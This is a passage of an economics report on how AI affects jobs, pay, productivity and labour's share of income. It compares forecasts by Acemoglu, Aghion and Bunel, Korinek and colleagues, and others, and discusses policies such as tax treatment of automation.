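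Measures of exposure have their own weakness, since they describe what AI could do in an occupation, not what employers have bought. The main one uses GPT-4's ratings of job tasks, and GPT-4 is several generations old. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results with several other measures. This is only partly reassuring, because most of these measures pick out much the same office jobs, so anything else that hit those jobs would affect the results from all of them. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't would avoid this problem, but firms that adopt AI differ in other ways, and some may stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do later.

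The ADP sample is not typical of the country either. It includes only firms that were ADP clients throughout the period, and few of them are very small. It also has a larger share of jobs exposed to AI than the overall economy. National surveys show a smaller gap in the same direction.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not as an estimate of what AI caused. AI probably accounts for some of the shortfall, since the shortfall closely follows the jobs where people hand whole tasks to AI, but the 19% figure is a poor guide to how much.

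### Almost no effect on pay

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked Danish surveys of AI use to official records of everyone's earnings and hours. They compared how pay and hours changed for workers and workplaces that adopted AI chatbots and for those that did not. Most employers in exposed occupations had chatbot initiatives, workers said the tools made them more productive, and new AI-related tasks were widespread. Yet average earnings and recorded hours did not change for either workers or workplaces.

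An earlier version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) ruled out labor market effects larger than 1%. It put average time savings at 3%, little of which reached workers as higher pay. A revised version followed workers for two years after adoption and ruled out effects larger than 2%. The result held for the heaviest users, workers who reported large gains, workplaces that had invested a lot, and early-career jobs.

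*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* did find more movement between occupations. According to a summary from the University of Chicago's business school, people who adopted chatbots tended to move into better-paid occupations where the tools were more useful, but too few did so to raise average earnings. Employers also gave workers new duties such as producing content, overseeing AI and connecting it to existing systems.

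The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to, because a firm can stop recruiting graduates without changing the pay of its existing staff. Graduates who were never hired are also missing from a comparison of workers who use AI with workers who don't. Some conflict remains, because Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect at workplaces or in early-career jobs. One possible explanation is that employers across an occupation cut hiring together, whether or not they had adopted AI, which the American method would detect but the Danish one would not. Another possibility is that AI is not the main reason young Americans are struggling. The two countries' labour markets also differ, and Danish workers who adopted chatbots early used much weaker AI than firms could buy in 2026.

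The two studies agree on pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that American employers adjusted how many young people they employed, but not base pay. Base pay excludes bonuses, and the finding covers only people who had a job. The task model also predicts fewer jobs at unchanged pay when wages are slow to fall. A weak job market for beginners could still lower wages later, as people who start in worse jobs compete for better ones.

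### How many people use AI, and how much time it saves

Close to half of American workers use AI, according to surveys cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Use is much higher among programmers, over 70% of whom reported using it daily in 2026, according to He and colleagues. Monroe writes in *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence* (2025) that better-paid American workers are more exposed to AI, though this depends on how they use it. Robots and office software mostly took over tasks in the middle of the pay scale, so AI is likely to affect different people most.

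By a rough calculation, AI might have added around 0.4% a year to output per hour across the economy in the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, or about 1.5% in total. This assumes that half of all workers use AI, that it saves each of them 3% of their time, as in the first Danish study, and that they use the saved time as productively as the rest of the day. Agents that work on their own may save far more time than chatbots, but the largest measured gains so far are in software, which employs a small part of the workforce.

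### Output per hour

An extra 0.4% a year would be worth having but hard to see in the official statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that American output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). A month later it raised the figure to 2.4%, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). It also raised the annualized growth rate for the third quarter alone from 3.6% to 4.9%. That last revision was larger than any plausible effect of AI in a single quarter.

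Growth of 2.4% is good but not unusual. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (September 2026) put average growth at 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2026. That is faster than the 1.5% in the 2007–2019 business cycle and equal to the average since 1947. Growth also did not speed up as AI spread. Output per hour in the business sector grew by 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025.

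Reuters suggests that higher productivity might explain why employers added only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter while the economy grew quickly. But output per hour rises whenever output grows faster than hours, whether firms need fewer people because of AI or hire cautiously for another reason and get more out of their existing staff.

AI can also raise output per hour without raising TFP, because companies have been spending enormous sums on data centres. Output per hour alone does not show how much of a gain comes from this extra capital and how much comes from AI making people better at their jobs.

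### The fall in the labour share

Labour's share of income in nonfarm businesses has fallen to its lowest level since the official series began in 1947. Fortune (2026) reported a record low of 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, and Quartz (2026) reported another of 53.7% for the first quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated the second-quarter share at 52.9%, then revised it to 52.8% in September.

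A broader measure, employees' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, was lower still at 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which cites the Commerce Department. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which less than half of American income went to workers.

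The two figures differ because the first covers only nonfarm businesses, while the second covers the whole economy. The first also counts part of what self-employed people earn as pay, assuming that an hour of their work is worth the same as an employee's, while the second counts only employees' pay.

Suppose the economy's total income is $100. Nonfarm businesses produce $76 of it and pay their employees $36. Statisticians count another $4 as the pay of self-employed owners, so labour's share in this sector is 40/76, or about 53%. Government and nonprofits produce $15, of which $13 is pay. The last $9 comes from housing and farms and includes almost no wages. Employees therefore receive $36 + $13 = $49, or 49% of all income. The 53% and 49% figures can both be true of the same economy.

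It would be easy to read a record low as machines taking workers' income, but the recent fall owes more to prices. The labour share can be written as

labour share = hourly pay ÷ (output per hour × price of output)

so it falls when productivity and prices together grow faster than pay. The table applies this to the business sector, using the September figures. Pay includes benefits and is not adjusted for inflation.

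| Year to | Hourly pay | Output per hour | Price of output | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second quarter of 2025 | +4.3% | +2.1% | +2.0% | about 0% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | +3.5% | +2.1% | +4.7% | about −3% |

Productivity grew at the same rate in both years. The labour share fell in the second year because prices rose much faster while pay growth slowed. A technology that cuts costs should hold prices down, so AI is not an obvious cause of the faster inflation. AI could have slowed pay growth by weakening workers' bargaining power, but these figures can't show whether it did. Workers did not share in the productivity gain. Adjusted for consumer prices, hourly pay in nonfarm businesses fell by 0.1% over the year while output per hour rose by 2.2%.

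Later revisions seem to have made the fall smaller. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a St. Louis Fed series updated on 5 November, shows labour's share down 1.8% from a year earlier in the second quarter and 1.6% in the third. These are percentages of the share itself, so a 1.6% fall is a little under one percentage point.

Not all the income that workers lost became profit. Nordqvist (2026), in *U.S. nonfarm business productivity rises*, points out that income that doesn't go to workers also covers depreciation, interest, rent and some taxes. Like earlier spending on short-lived computers, a boom in AI chips could lower the labour share by raising depreciation, even if owners end up no richer. Profits also rose, with profit per unit of output at companies outside finance growing by 17.8% in the year to mid-2026.

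The fall in the labor share since the pandemic also looks much like earlier ones. The New York Fed's *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) finds that the share moved with the business cycle much as it used to, and that shifts of activity within the economy contributed about as much as in earlier periods. If AI had begun to replace workers on a large scale, the pattern might look different, although an effect that had only just begun would be hard to distinguish from the older trend.

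## How large could AI's gains be, and who would receive them?

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth in output per hour over a decade range from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points, according to research that Haskel and Corrado cite. Over those ten years, AI would make a country a little over 1% richer at the low end and about 40% richer at the high end. Most of these forecasters use the same short formula but disagree about the numbers that go into it.

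### Acemoglu's calculation

The lowest forecast is Acemoglu's, first released in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from a result called Hulten's theorem. If a task accounts for 1% of an economy's costs and becomes 20% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.2% more with the same resources. Adding this up over all tasks gives

TFP gain = share of GDP from affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

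It makes no difference to this total whether AI replaces a worker or helps one. Only the saving counts.

In the formula, the affected share is the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up, multiplied by the fraction of those tasks where using it would be profitable. The cost saving is the percentage saving on labour multiplied by labour's share of the cost, because AI that saves an accountant's time doesn't reduce the office rent.

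Acemoglu took the first number, about 20% of GDP, from researchers who rated how much language models could speed up each task in official American job descriptions. The second, 23%, comes from a study of computer vision, which found that at current costs American firms would profit from using AI in that fraction of suitable tasks. The labour saving of 27% is the average from two trials, one of professional writing (40%) and one of customer support (14%). Labour's share of costs in the exposed work is 53.5%. The result is

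0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

or 0.66% over ten years, which is less than 0.07% a year. The first version gave 0.71%. Acemoglu then cut that to 0.55%, because the trials covered tasks that are easy to learn, and AI will probably save less on work where success depends on context and is hard to measure. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post on that version, comments that 0.71 percentage points a year would have been a plausible estimate.

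### Ten times as much from the same formula

*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses different numbers in the formula and gets 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two calculations. The last column here shows what Acemoglu's result would have been if he had changed only that input.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's result with only this changed |
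| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of GDP exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | |

Exposure matters most, and the 60% figure comes from a study that looked at the abilities each job requires instead of its tasks. That is a looser test, since a job can require abilities that AI has even if AI can't do much of the work. Aghion and Bunel's other changes are easier to defend. Acemoglu's 23% assumes the cost of AI stays constant for a decade. Aghion and Bunel let computing costs keep falling by 22% a year, which makes AI worth using in about half of the exposed tasks by the end of the decade. Their 40% saving adds a trial in which programmers worked 56% faster, which Acemoglu had left out because the task was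 too narrow, and uses a later, higher figure for customer support.

They estimate that AI could add between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points to annual productivity growth, so even economists who accept the formula and read the same studies can't narrow the answer down much. As a check, they looked at earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe during the electricity boom of the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. Both booms ended after about a decade.

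### Inputs older than today's AI

Acemoglu's inputs for exposure, profitability and savings all predate AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. The exposure ratings date from 2023, and both trials tested chatbots that suggested text.

The exposure figure now looks too low. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) estimate that by late 2025 people were making significant use of Claude for 14% of American work, weighted by pay, even with use that only assists a worker counted at half. They assume that by mid-2026 AI handled about a tenth of the work in those tasks and raised productivity on it by 35% to 57%. Their numbers imply a TFP gain of 0.25% to 0.4% so far, around half of Acemoglu's ten-year total, with about eight years left. The time savings workers report in surveys would imply a larger gain if people used all the saved time productively.

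The 27% saving that Acemoglu assumed may still be about right for finished products, if programming is typical. In Demirer and colleagues' data, AI coding tools raised finished software releases by only about 30%. Agents that also test and release software would increase the saving.

### What Acemoglu expected for workers

Acemoglu predicted that AI would widen pay gaps less than earlier automation did, because it affects demographic groups more evenly. But he found no evidence that AI would narrow those gaps, and he expected capital's income to grow relative to labour's. He also showed that AI could widen pay gaps even while making less-skilled workers better at some tasks, if the price of what they produce fell far enough.

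Acemoglu has barely changed his forecast. In June 2026 he still expected a TFP gain of about 0.55% over a decade, with firms profitably automating about 5% of tasks and GDP rising by 1% to 1.5%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. He argued that most studies of AI and productivity cover easy, well-defined tasks, which are not typical of the economy. He said huge gains from automation would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly any work a person can), and he doubted that AGI was near.

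A month later he joined more than 200 economists, executives and researchers in signing an open letter about AI's economic effects. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), the letter urged governments to prepare for a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution". His signing it suggests that his 0.55% is a central guess and not a ceiling, though someone can think such a change unlikely within ten years and still want governments to prepare for it.

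### What the formula leaves out

Making a task cheaper raises output once. If AI also speeds up research, it could raise growth every year. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the biggest problem with Acemoglu's paper is that it leaves out this effect. Aghion and Bunel also leave it out, and say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether AI is more like the light bulb, which raised growth only until everyone had one, or the microscope, which kept leading to new discoveries.

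Korinek and colleagues included research in their model and found that it adds little by 2030. Even in their most extreme scenario, the stock of useful ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI, because research in the model still depends on physical work and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. But the model doesn't let AI research improve AI itself, so it can't test the mechanism that people who expect explosive growth have in mind. The economists accept that their figure is probably too low.

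### Why one slow step holds back the rest

If a new drug takes two years of laboratory work and eight years of clinical trials, AI that makes the laboratory work ten times faster cuts the total from ten years to 8.2. Even if AI made the laboratory work instantaneous, the drug would still take eight years. Economists call a step that limits the whole process in this way, like the trials, a weak link. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer gives each of us 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix (a standard calculation on a table of numbers) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

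Whole industries can be weak links too. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth, based on its effects in 65 American industries. The projected gains are largest in knowledge-intensive services and smallest in manual work. As the products of fast-improving industries become cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to the slow-improving ones, which lowers average productivity growth (the Baumol effect).

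In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use weak links to study both past and future growth. Their figures come from version 0.4 (29 March 2026), which they mark as preliminary. They find that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, 87% of the growth in American TFP between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

That seems to contradict Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that automation added only 3.4% to TFP over 36 years, but the two pairs of economists count different gains. Suppose a clerk processes an invoice for $3, and the cost of doing it with software falls gradually from $10. The firm switches when the software also costs $3, so it saves nothing at first. It gains later as the software gets cheaper while the clerk would still cost $3. Jones and Tonetti count all of those later gains, and estimate that machines improve at a given task at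 least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do. Acemoglu and Restrepo count a single saving of 30% when the machine takes over. Acemoglu's forecast for AI also uses a single saving, so if Jones and Tonetti are right about the past, it leaves out much of what AI might add as it improves at work it already does.

Jones and Tonetti's evidence is fairly weak, however. Nobody has a record of which tasks machines took over in which year, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". They also had to assume that firms automated the tasks where labour was unusually expensive. In their earlier draft, the gap between machines and people was at least 5 points a year.

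They project that if AI continues the historical pattern, growth will speed up but reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth eventually explodes, and incomes become infinite in the model around 2060. The explosion takes that long because machines must first take over the last weak links.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, replies that little in this model is specific to AI. Companies have a strong incentive to aim their research at their bottlenecks, but in the model new ideas improve all tasks generally. The model also treats AI as ordinary equipment, although in programming it is becoming more like a worker whom a firm can copy. Coey doesn't offer an alternative model, but these omissions would all make the projections too slow.

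### Three scenarios for 2030

The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published Korinek and colleagues' model in September 2026. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in people believing that AI will be important. Outside economists, including Acemoglu, Autor and Restrepo, commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse it. The model's three scenarios are not predictions, and Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to them.

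In the model, AI can affect only "cognitive" occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office work, which employ 62% of American workers. The remaining workers, including builders, drivers, cooks and cleaners, form a second group.

The middle scenario, called substantial, shows how the parts fit together. By 2030 AI can help with 30% of all work tasks, and people use it for 40% of the work in them, so AI is involved in 12% of work. It does three-quarters of that alone, or 9% of all work. One new task appears for every four it takes over, so workers lose 6.75% of their tasks on balance. Labour's share of income falls by about the same percentage, from 60% to 56%. (The official series for nonfarm businesses is already lower than that, so the change is more informative than the level.)

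Demand for cognitive workers falls, but their wages adjust slowly, closing half the gap to their new level in a year, so employers lay people off in the meantime. Those people look for other jobs, mostly outside cognitive work, where they have trouble competing. Unemployment rises until the growing occupations have absorbed them.

The table compares the scenarios at the start of 2030. Wages and GDP are relative to an economy without AI.

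| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage | | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage | | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
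| Wage in other occupations | | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario reaches roughly Acemoglu's ten-year TFP gain in six years. The substantial scenario is close to what banks and consultancies forecast in 2023 and to what the public expects. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults, and the typical answers implied a GDP gain of 8.6%. Opinions varied widely, and about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time at all, even on tasks that suit it.

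In the extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15% a year, compared with 4.7% at the peak of the dot-com boom in 1999, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Workers' total pay is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, because the fall in their share of income offsets the economy's growth. The average wage still rises by 9.7% because fewer workers share that total. Owners of capital receive nearly all the extra income, and theirs rises by 81%. Total pay falls by 31% in cognitive occupations and rises by a similar dollar amount elsewhere. Restoring the cognitive workers' income would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined.

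This would reverse what happened after 1980, when graduates gained and manual workers without degrees lost. But the 34% gain for manual workers depends on the model's assumption that robotics will not advance, which may not hold. The division into two groups is also crude. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* suggests that displaced programmers might become nurses, but registered nurses count as cognitive workers in the model. The same page lists criticisms that the economists have not yet addressed. Some reviewers doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data show.

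### When wages rise as labour's share falls

Labour's share of income falls in all three scenarios, while the average wage rises. The model's approximate wage equation shows why.

growth in average wage = (share of tasks done with AI × productivity gain on them) − ⅔ × rise in the price of capital

The price of capital is the cost of renting equipment, including AI chips. The ⅔ is capital's share of income (40%) divided by labour's (60%). In the substantial scenario, the first term is 12% × 0.45, or 5.4%, where 0.45 is a logarithm equivalent to a 57% rise in productivity. Wages would rise by about 5.4% if firms could get all the equipment they wanted at the old price. But because firms all want more chips and data centres at once, the price of capital rises by nearly 5%, and wages rise by only about 2%.

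Whether workers gain therefore depends heavily on how quickly the economy can build more equipment. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the price of equipment increases its supply by 3%. The table shows how the average wage changes under other assumptions.

| Extra capital per 1% rise in its price | Average wage, substantial | Average wage, extreme | Labour share, extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
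| 1% | −1.6% | −9.2% | 41.2% |
| 3% | +2.1% | +9.7% | 45.2% |
| 6% | +3.7% | +18.3% | 46.9% |
| No limit | +5.6% | +30.1% | 49.1% |

The labour share falls a long way in every row of the extreme scenario, but the change in the average wage ranges from −9% to +30%, so the labour share is a poor guide to whether workers are better off. The economists admit that 3% is more than saving at past rates would provide in five years. They chose it because companies can build data centres in a year or two with money from around the world. If shortages of chips or electricity slow construction, wages will be lower than in their main results.

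Wages can also fall when the saving from AI is small, as with so-so automation. In one version of the model, capital is scarce and AI spreads as widely as in the substantial scenario, but it does 90% of its work alone and creates no new tasks. GDP rises by 7.2%, but workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP.

Cognitive workers might lose mainly pay or mainly jobs, depending on how quickly their wages adjust. If wages adjusted at once in the extreme scenario, they would fall by 42%, and unemployment among these workers would be 2.6%. If wages hardly adjusted, they would end up 2.8% higher than without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. Looking only at the wages of people still in work could miss most of the harm in the second case.

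### If machines could do all essential work

Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, with more than half of cognitive work still done without AI. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks further ahead, to when computing power ("compute") can do any economically valuable work. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which growth can't continue without, such as scientific research or energy production, from supplementary work, which it can, and which might include live entertainment or hospitality. As compute expands, machines take over all of the bottleneck work, but they may never take over some of the supplementary work, because the compute is worth more elsewhere.

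People would still have jobs and earn wages, but the value of the compute that could replace their work would set those wages. Suppose the compute needed to do an hour of an accountant's work could earn $40 in another use. No firm would then pay an accountant much more than $40 an hour. Competition would also stop firms from paying much less, because an hour of the accountant's time frees $40 worth of compute. Whether accountants would earn more or less than they do now depends on how much compute it takes to reproduce their work.

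From then on, growth comes from adding compute, and wages stop keeping up. If workers earn $50 of a total income of $100, and compute expands until total income is $1,000, workers still earn about $50. Their share falls from 50% to 5% and keeps falling toward zero, though nobody's pay has been cut. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, describe this as growth decoupled from human labour. This decoupling would be far more complete than the one economists have debated since 1980, because in Restrepo's model faster growth eventually no longer raises wages.

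How suddenly workers lose pay or jobs depends on whether firms are short of compute or waiting for the technology. If the technology exists but compute is limited, firms adopt it gradually and wages in the affected jobs decline slowly. If compute is plentiful, firms adopt each new system as soon as it works, and people can lose their jobs or much of their pay suddenly. The shortage of AI chips may therefore be delaying losses for some workers, even though scarce capital also lowers average wages in Korinek and colleagues' model.

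### How quickly could this happen?

Acemoglu thinks huge gains would need something close to AGI, so much of the disagreement about growth is about when such AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects it very soon. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. One forecaster's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates moved only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August.

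In November 2026, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* sharply shortened its forecasts. All the forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading company. If AI can do AI research, each system helps build a better one, which computers and electric motors did not do.

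The case for a slower change rests mostly on history, especially the roughly thirty years factories took to get much out of electricity. AI is also spreading unevenly. In late 2025, only 18% of American firms used it, though those firms employed 32% of workers, according to Census Bureau figures that Korinek and colleagues cite. Most firms that use AI apply it to a few tasks and only some of the time. Hospitals, courts and building sites also have rules and physical limits that a better model doesn't remove.

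AI's gains will probably not take thirty years to arrive, though. Close to half of American workers were using AI within four years of ChatGPT's release, while only 37% used a computer at work in 1989, eight years after IBM launched its PC. Factory owners had to redesign their plants themselves, but AI agents can do some of the work of fitting AI into a company's systems, as they already do in software. It is much less clear whether they can speed up the parts of that process that depend on regulators, customers or construction crews.

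Even if the AI Futures Project is right about what AI will be able to do, the effects by 2030 depend on how much firms use it. Suppose AI can do as much as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, with the same gain on each task, but firms adopt it only as widely as in the modest one. AI would then do 10% of work instead of 30%, and the TFP gain would be about 5% by Acemoglu's formula, which is closer to the substantial scenario's 3% than to the extreme scenario's 13%.

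## Can AI be steered toward helping workers?

Acemoglu and colleagues argue in their paper on pro-worker AI that companies build too much AI that replaces people and too little that extends what people can do. They want governments to shift the balance. That could work only if inventors respond to incentives, and it is worth trying only if today's incentives encourage the wrong inventions. There is good evidence that inventors respond, and some evidence that incentives are bad, though little of the evidence of bad incentives comes from AI.

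### Why invention has a direction

Inventors tend to work on what pays. Acemoglu developed this idea into a theory of directed technical change in papers from 1998 and 2002. Prices influence inventors because employers will pay more for a tool that saves nurses time when nurses' wages are high. Market size matters because a tool that three million people can use sells more copies than one for thirty thousand. Earlier research matters too, since engineers build on existing knowledge.

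Price and market size can push inventors in opposite directions. When more people graduate from college, graduates become cheaper relative to other workers, which makes tools for them less attractive to develop, but there are also more graduates to use those tools. Market size matters more if firms can fairly easily replace one group with the other. Acemoglu suggested that the college boom of the 1960s and 1970s pushed inventors toward technology for graduates, which later helped raise the college premium.

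Suppose a software company can build either a program that replaces claims clerks or a tool that helps nurses take on harder cases. The clerk program would earn $100 for each of 1 million jobs if it worked, and it has a 20% chance of working, so its expected value is $20 million. The nursing tool would earn $50 for each of 3 million jobs, but it has only a 10% chance of working because there is less research to build on, so its expected value is $15 million. A subsidy of $25 per nurse would raise that to $22.5 million and lead the company to build the nursing tool instead. If the resulting research then raised the chance of success to 15%, the next nursing tool would be worth $22.5 million without a subsidy, so a temporary policy can have a lasting effect.

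Clean energy is the best-measured real case of steering innovation. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Philippe Aghion and co-authors compared car companies that faced different fuel prices because they sold in different countries. When fuel prices, including tax, were 10% higher, companies filed about 10% more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles and about 6% fewer on combustion engines. Companies that had filed many combustion patents in the past also filed more new ones, as the theory predicts.

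A fuel tax works because it falls on what does the damage. No similar price rises with the number of people a program displaces. Electric motors are also easy to tell from petrol engines, but the same language model can help a clerk write letters or write them in the clerk's place. The car study is good evidence that money can redirect research, but it doesn't show that governments could direct money well in AI.

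In *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (Conversations with Tyler, 2026), Acemoglu tells the economist Tyler Cowen about a new paper he wrote with Autor and two others. It finds that where young workers are scarce, invention picks up and income per head rises. Acemoglu adds that Japanese, South Korean and, to some extent, German carmakers created new tasks by redesigning jobs around their robots, and that American carmakers did not. If so, firms with the same machines can choose how to use them.

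### Why firms might automate too much

Employers can profit from automation that isn't the most productive option, though they should normally buy whatever raises productivity most. When a machine replaces someone who earned more than they could elsewhere, the employer keeps the difference, and society gains nothing from that transfer. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that this kind of automation has cancelled most of the productivity gain from automation since 1980. A manager in a bitter dispute with a union may also automate to weaken it, whereas a tool that makes the staff more important would strengthen the union.

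Developers build what employers will buy. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the leading AI companies are already good at selling automation to large firms, and that start-ups often hope to sell their products to the same companies or be acquired by them. A tool that helps people may take years to develop, and workers have to be willing to learn it.

Good technology can also stall for commercial reasons. Acemoglu gives an example in *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, a July 2026 essay that the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) published in translation. The speech-recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was 95% accurate in 1997, but consumers got little from it for twenty years because of takeovers, poor compatibility and a badly chosen market.

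The AI laboratories' goals may also matter. Several laboratories exist to build AGI, and Acemoglu and colleagues think this ambition draws talent toward replacing people, even where helping them would be profitable.

They also accept a simpler possible explanation, that tools that help workers are harder to build or less profitable. They call their view that firms neglect such tools an "informal assessment". They give no figures for how much AI spending goes to each kind of tool, so the case for a market failure rests mainly on theory and evidence from older machines.

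### Does the tax system favour machines?

Taxes are the best-documented of these incentives. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimate that American taxes take 25.5% to 33.5% of what an employer spends on a worker. The lower figure covers payroll and income taxes, plus about three percentage points because people value benefits such as health insurance at less than they cost. The higher figure also includes the public support people lose when they take a job. The tax rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

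Much of that fall came from rules on when companies can deduct what they spend. Under the ordinary schedule, the buyer of a $100,000 machine with a ten-year tax life deducts $10,000 in the first year, $18,000 in the second and the rest later. "Full expensing" lets the buyer deduct all $100,000 in the first year.

The tax rate on labour applies to the whole cost of a worker, but the rate on a machine applies only to the owner's return after wear and tear. Suppose an employer can either pay $60,000 a year for a worker, including benefits, or buy a $300,000 machine that does the same job. The machine loses $42,000 (14%) of its value each year, and its owners want an after-tax return of $12,000 (4%).

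| | Worker | Machine, 20% rate | Machine, 10% rate | Machine, 5% rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly cost without tax | $44,700 | $54,000 | $54,000 | $54,000 |
| Tax | $15,300 | $3,000 | $1,300 | $600 |
| Cost to the employer | $60,000 | $57,000 | $55,300 | $54,600 |
| Tax as a share of cost | 25.5% | 5.3% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

The employer buys the machine in every case. But the worker was willing to do the job for $44,700 after tax, while the machine uses about $54,000 worth of resources a year. If the worker finds no other job, the economy has replaced a cheaper way of doing the work with a more expensive one. The actual difference is somewhat smaller, because the machine's price includes the taxes its builders paid on their wages. The cut from 20% to 5% lowers the machine's cost by only about 4%, so it should change only decisions that were already close.

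The argument is much weaker if displaced workers soon find other jobs, because their new employers pay the same taxes. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* makes this point about supermarket staff, who can do other useful work once self-checkout machines arrive. But most Americans who lost work to robots left the labour force.

Congress has since favoured equipment further. Full expensing began to phase out in 2023, but the One Big Beautiful Bill Act restored it permanently in 2025, so the tax rate on new equipment is probably close to 5% again. The same law lets companies immediately deduct the cost of developing software in the United States, including programmers' pay.

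In Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's model, the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Moving to these rates from those of the 2010s would raise employment by 4%, but the benefit to people would equal only a 0.4% rise in consumption. ITIF (2020) disputes the comparison of tax rates and says that higher taxes on machinery would significantly reduce wage growth.

One study that the three economists cite gives ITIF some support. Employment grew about 2% more in American counties more exposed to faster tax deductions for equipment than in less exposed ones, and wages did not change. Some of those jobs may have come from other counties, but the growth would still be surprising if tax breaks for equipment mainly destroyed jobs. Cutting taxes on labour looks safer than raising them on machines, and in the model it raises employment more than the capital tax cuts of 2000 to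 2018 did.

If Congress won't change the main tax rates, the best policy in the model is an extra tax of about 10% on machines that do work at which people still have an advantage. Firms would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10%. Unlike a general robot tax, this tax would exempt machines that are far better than people. Employment would rise by 1.1% and output would fall by 0.1%.

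To tax automation, inspectors would need to know what each program replaced and how much it saved. Gans (2025) doubts that there is a clear line between automation and labour. In the usual task model, either a machine or a person does each task. The model in *Is the Dividing Line between AI Automation and Labour Clear?* lets both contribute to the same task, so there may be no point at which a firm has clearly automated it.

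### What governments buy and fund

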